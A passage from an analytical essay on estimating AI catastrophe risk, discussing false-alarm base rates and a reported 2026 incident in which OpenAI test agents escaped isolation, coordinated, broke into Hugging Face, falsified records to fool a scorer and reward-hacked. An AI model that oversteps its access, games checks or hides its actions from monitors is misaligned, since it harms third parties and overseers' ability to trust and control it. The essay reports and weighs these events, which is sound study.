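The study's figure of 4 in 88, about 5%, doesn't measure how often warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner began with cases that critics had already named rather than a sample of all warnings. Their definition also leaves out any alarm that authorities ignored, however foolish, and unsettled cases may yet turn out to be false. Most of the cases concerned chemicals, food, medicine or pollution, and none was a risk of human extinction. A government could learn from them to take warnings about a new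 pesticide seriously, but they offer very little guidance about superintelligence.

### Can we infer anything about AI?

The five cases give only weak support to the argument that the fear of AI is probably wrong because past fears of catastrophe were wrong. Nobody has built grey goo or a mirror bacterium, so only three of the fears have been tested, and people took precautions in one of those. With three cases and no disasters, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%, for a disaster in the next case. That isn't a serious estimate for AI, but it shows that three cases are too few to prove much.

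The count also has the same problem as Alexander's count of inventions, because no one survives an extinction to record it. If 1,000 civilisations each tried five technologies in turn, and each technology had a 50% chance of killing everyone in the civilisation that tried it, about 31 civilisations would survive all five. Historians in each of those could truthfully write that all five predictions of doom had been wrong, just as they could if the technologies had been harmless.

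To judge whether earlier technologies were dangerous, we need evidence besides our survival. Physicists have it for the fears that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and that particle colliders would create dangerous black holes. They measured how readily nitrogen fuses, and they can see dense stars that such black holes would have destroyed. We understand why those fears were wrong, but the reasons don't apply to AI. Smaller disasters can also provide evidence, because people survive to count them. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a method that predicts a rare catastrophe also predicts the right number of smaller accidents.

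Scott Alexander has made a different objection, that repeated false alarms about a danger that grows over time don't show that it will never arrive. For years, people wrongly predicted that Fidel Castro was about to die, but he did eventually die. Similarly, people might worry about each new AI model because it uses more computing power than the last, and be wrong several times before they are right.

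Suppose a doctor is testing a drug at ten increasing doses. She thinks there is a 10% chance that all ten are safe, and a 90% chance that one of them is the first lethal dose, with each of the ten equally likely. The chance that the first dose is lethal is therefore 9%. If the patient survives five doses, the probabilities become:

- 18% that all ten doses are safe (0.10 / 0.55)
- 16% that the next dose is lethal (0.09 / 0.55).

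The five safe doses ruled out half of the ways in which the drug could have been lethal, so they nearly doubled both the probability that it is harmless and the probability that the next dose will be lethal. Alexander is right that the doctor shouldn't relax, but the false alarms are some evidence of safety, as critics say. After nine safe doses, the chance that the drug is harmless at every dose would be 53%.

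Earlier false alarms count for much more if the warnings were confident. Suppose a colleague had said that each of five doses of a drug had an 80% chance of killing a patient. If that were right, the patient would have had only a 0.03% chance of surviving all five. If the patient did survive, we would have good reason to stop listening to that colleague, though not to assume that the drug was safe. So critics who cite earlier false alarms about AI need to show what people predicted, how confidently and by when, because someone who said only that AI would eventually become dangerous has not yet been proved wrong.

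Warnings can also turn out to be right. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price recalls the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. They feared that cold weather would keep the rubber seals in its booster rockets from working. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of losing a shuttle by then would have been 0.025% if the managers' figure was correct and 22% if the engineers' was.

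Price uses the case to argue that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would cause. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent, whereas emergency rooms examine many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack. He favors the emergency room's approach for risks of extinction. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk.

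Nobody could show that AI meets that standard. Even a careful safety argument has perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, so it could show that the risk is as low as one in 10 million only if catastrophe were very unlikely even if the argument were flawed. If developers had to meet the standard before going ahead, they would have to stop, whatever the true risk. Price uses the figure to argue that even a very small risk of extinction deserves serious attention, not that developers must stop. Similarly, an emergency room can tolerate many false alarms because examining a patient is easy, but its doctors don't operate on everyone who arrives with chest pain.

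## How much of the danger from AI has been observed, and what is acted on before it is?

People can now compare parts of the argument for AI catastrophe with real events, though nobody can calculate the risk the way physicists did for igniting the atmosphere. The best-documented event took place in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

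### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. It cut the agents off from the internet, and it switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release.

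Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part.

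Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They tried to find a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and wrongly assumed that it would check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions online. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did nothing to improve their results. (Words such as "assumed" describe the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked. They don't imply that the models had conscious thoughts.)

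### Which steps have evidence?

The table gives a rough judgement of the evidence, as of October 2026, for the main steps in the argument for catastrophe. It also covers concealment and coordination, which would make it harder for people to stop AI systems from taking control.

| Step | Evidence | What nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|
| Broad capability | Direct | A system better than the best humans at nearly everything |
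| Pursuit of unintended aims | Direct, for narrow aims such as passing a test | A lasting aim that conflicts with human survival |
| Action outside authorised limits | Direct | Action on a scale that threatens a society |
| Concealment | Partial | Long-term deception of the people in charge |
| Coordination among agents | Direct | A group that people could not shut down |
| Lasting loss of human control | None | Any case |

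The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described systems that could write software, create realistic images and answer expert questions in mathematics and science, but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. More than 100 experts contributed, including Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as an adviser, so this evidence of broad capability doesn't come only from people who expect a catastrophe. AI has improved since then, and faster than forecasters expected in 2022. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The AI Futures Project's fear that AI will soon improve itself is therefore still based on a forecast.

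Engineers have known for at least a decade that AI systems can pursue unintended aims. In OpenAI's example, a program for a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. This is called reward hacking, and it happens when a system finds an unintended way to earn the reward its developers use to train it. OpenAI found that more elaborate cheating became more common during the training of a model that contributed to the incident, and that the training sometimes rewarded this cheating. These cases support the premise that nobody knows how to make a trained system adopt exactly the aims people want. They don't show that the difference between a system's aims and the intended ones will be large enough to cause a catastrophe, which is the gap Grace pointed out.

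The incident also bears on Bostrom's claim that systems with almost any goal have reason to acquire resources and preserve themselves. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords, access and information because these might be useful to the group. But a goal can also give a system reason to sacrifice itself. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results.

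The evidence of concealment is weaker. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified part of those records. Every case they saw was a small test, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. The investigators acknowledge that they could have missed more skilful attempts. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the records OpenAI gave them, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

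Coordination was perhaps the most surprising part. Agents divided up the work, recruited others and followed instructions from a few organisers, though they also interfered with one another's work. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems, but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. Others read the messages, wrote that the activity was unethical and left. A group can therefore do things that some of its members would refuse to do alone, but we can't assume that all copies of a model will cooperate against people.

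Nobody has observed a lasting loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests six days later. The *Singapore Consensus* treats experiments in which AI systems undermine human control as early evidence about particular abilities, not as evidence that present systems could escape for good. Experts disagree widely about how likely such an escape is, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report*.

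### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still think they show little about extinction. The agents had impossible tasks, an unusually long time to work on them and fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI sells. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

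OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it gives to customers. In some cases, the models' tendency to break into systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI, whose models caused the incident, and it calls some of them preliminary. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring by studying what the agents did, and it is easier to detect behaviour you have already seen. The concern remains even if a faulty test explains the incident. OpenAI says it can't easily make sure every task is solvable when it trains models on such a large scale, so its agents will probably meet impossible tasks again. In July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had broken into three organisations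 during badly configured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The sceptic has a stronger case about the harm. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires AI systems to do more than $1 trillion of damage, and no damage in these reports comes close to that. No agent tried to hurt anyone. As Richards and colleagues would expect, the agents depended throughout on computers that people owned and could switch off.

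But Richards and colleagues also expect people to notice a growing danger and intervene, and the incident is evidence against this. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and going online without permission. A month later, a security alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's leaders learned how important the messages were only after the attack. Checkpoints help only if the person who sees a warning understands it and has the authority to stop the work.

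### How far should this move an estimate?

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The investigation is good evidence that agents can escape their limits and work together, but the suggestion that there may be no further warning is a forecast.

If such an incident is twice as likely in a world where AI will destroy humanity as in one where it won't, the superforecasters' 0.38% should rise to about 0.76% and the experts' 3% to about 5.8%. But nobody can measure that ratio. Someone who already expected AI agents to misbehave in tests and thought engineers would fix the problem could reasonably barely change their estimate.

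Carlsmith's argument shows where most of the disagreement remains. Suppose someone thinks recent events have fully established his first three premises, that people can build powerful goal-directed systems, will want to, and will find it much harder to make them safe than to make them attractive to use. This goes further than the evidence does. His credences for the other three premises then give

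0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = about 25%.

A sceptic who gave each of those three premises a 10% chance would get 0.1%. The two could agree about everything that happened in July 2026 and still differ by a factor of about 250, because nobody has yet observed anything like the later steps.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

AI companies sometimes take precautions before they have evidence that a model is dangerous. OpenAI grades certain dangerous abilities as "High" or "Critical". On 7 August 2026, it said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

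"Cannot rule out" can describe very different probabilities. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and that its tests would reveal this 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80) = about 7%.

The company's tests have lowered the probability of the danger from 20% to 7%, but the company still can't rule it out. It could have said "can't rule out" at 20% or at 90% too. Readers who take the phrase to mean "probably" mistake a possibility for a likely outcome, as critics describe, but a company can take precautions at 7% without making that mistake.

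OpenAI strengthened its controls on Astra 25 days before it confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. If it had waited, its staff would have spent that time working with a Critical model under weaker controls. This shows why it can be sensible to act before there is proof. But OpenAI both set the threshold and decided that Astra had reached it, and it was judging what the model could do, not whether it had caused or would cause harm.

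In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, a "High" rating for biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

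In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of how AI affects novices' work in a real laboratory. They divided 153 people into a group that could use AI and a group that had only the internet, and asked both to complete a series of virology tasks. The main measure was the share of people who completed the core series of tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

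This is evidence that AI did not turn many novices into competent virologists in mid-2025. But those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to AI nearly tripling it. The trial also didn't measure how AI affects the work of trained biologists, or how the models of late 2026 would affect anyone's. Its results came out seven months after OpenAI's decision, so to use them the company would have had to delay the product or release it unprotected in the meantime.

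One precaution came before the danger was confirmed, and the other came before a trial that found no clear sign of danger. Neither outcome shows whether the decision was reasonable, just as a house that doesn't burn down doesn't prove the insurance was a waste. Two cases are too few to show how often "cannot rule out" turns out to be a false alarm.

The phrase is again open to the generality charge if tests are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. If nobody could trust any test, companies would be unable to rule out danger in any new model, and the phrase would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Companies haven't reached that point. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 fell below the company's threshold for helping people make new kinds of biological or chemical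 weapons, because the model's weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic did treat the model as able to help people make known kinds.

### Were the responses in proportion?

The practical version of the inflation charge is that people accept that a danger is uncertain but respond as if it were likely. The table compares OpenAI's main responses with what the company knew when it made them.

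| Response | What OpenAI knew | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Biology safeguards, July 2025 | It could not rule out the danger | Some answers to users' questions |
| Controls on Astra, August 2026 | It could not rule out the Critical level | Internal work that fell short of the new controls |
| Training pause, August 2026 | Its agents had attacked another company | Two weeks of one kind of training, and a longer delay to its largest run |
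| Restricted access to Astra, September 2026 | Astra had reached the Critical level | Wide access to its full abilities in cyberattack |
| Shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model did not reliably stay within its limits | A public release planned for October |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for models it planned to release. The company says its response involved "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September, another agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other training, testing and use that involved tools for its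 most capable models. OpenAI intended to resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers the shelved release.

OpenAI added safeguards and carried on when it knew least, and made larger sacrifices once its agents had caused harm or a model had failed a test. These responses were temporary or easy to reverse, and a company could justify any of them by the harm a cyberattack or disease outbreak would do, without estimating the probability of extinction. By the threshold rule, such measures are worth taking at a much lower probability than a $20 trillion halt, so taking them doesn't mean treating a mere possibility as likely. They don't justify a long halt either, and someone who wants one still has to argue for the steps that nobody has observed.

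The clearest mistake was to do too little about a danger that had already been observed. By June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents breaking the rules, but the test continued. CyberScoop reports that the company considers the attack as much a failure to give its models the right aims as a failure of security. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At that point the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to continue, as Price recommends for risks of extinction, but here a false alarm only interrupts an experiment.

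Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend particular policies. A 30-minute rule avoids much of the dilemma because staff can reverse a pause the same day, whereas a government can't easily reverse an international treaty.

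### When a company says the risk is low

A decision to release a model also depends on a judgement about dangers nobody has fully measured. In early 2026, Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by acting on aims nobody intended. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it warned that similar behaviour might have gone undetected. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents.

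Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the new rating on a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, and that a severe and widespread problem with their aims that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". The report also lists ways the argument could fail: models might be better at acting in secret than Anthropic believes, might recognise tests more often, or might change suddenly as they grow.

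The rating raises the same questions as a high P(doom), and "very unlikely" is as vague as Narayanan and Kapoor's "negligible". Anthropic can cite tests of its models, which Cowen could not do when he called extinction a "distant possibility". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to act outside the limits people give it, and that the company's tests now include impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. But if models can recognise when they are being tested, their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that they will behave well elsewhere.

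Outside reviewers could help if they see enough of the evidence. In October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The three reviewers call their work relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. They expect different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has announced that it will give independent evaluators more access.
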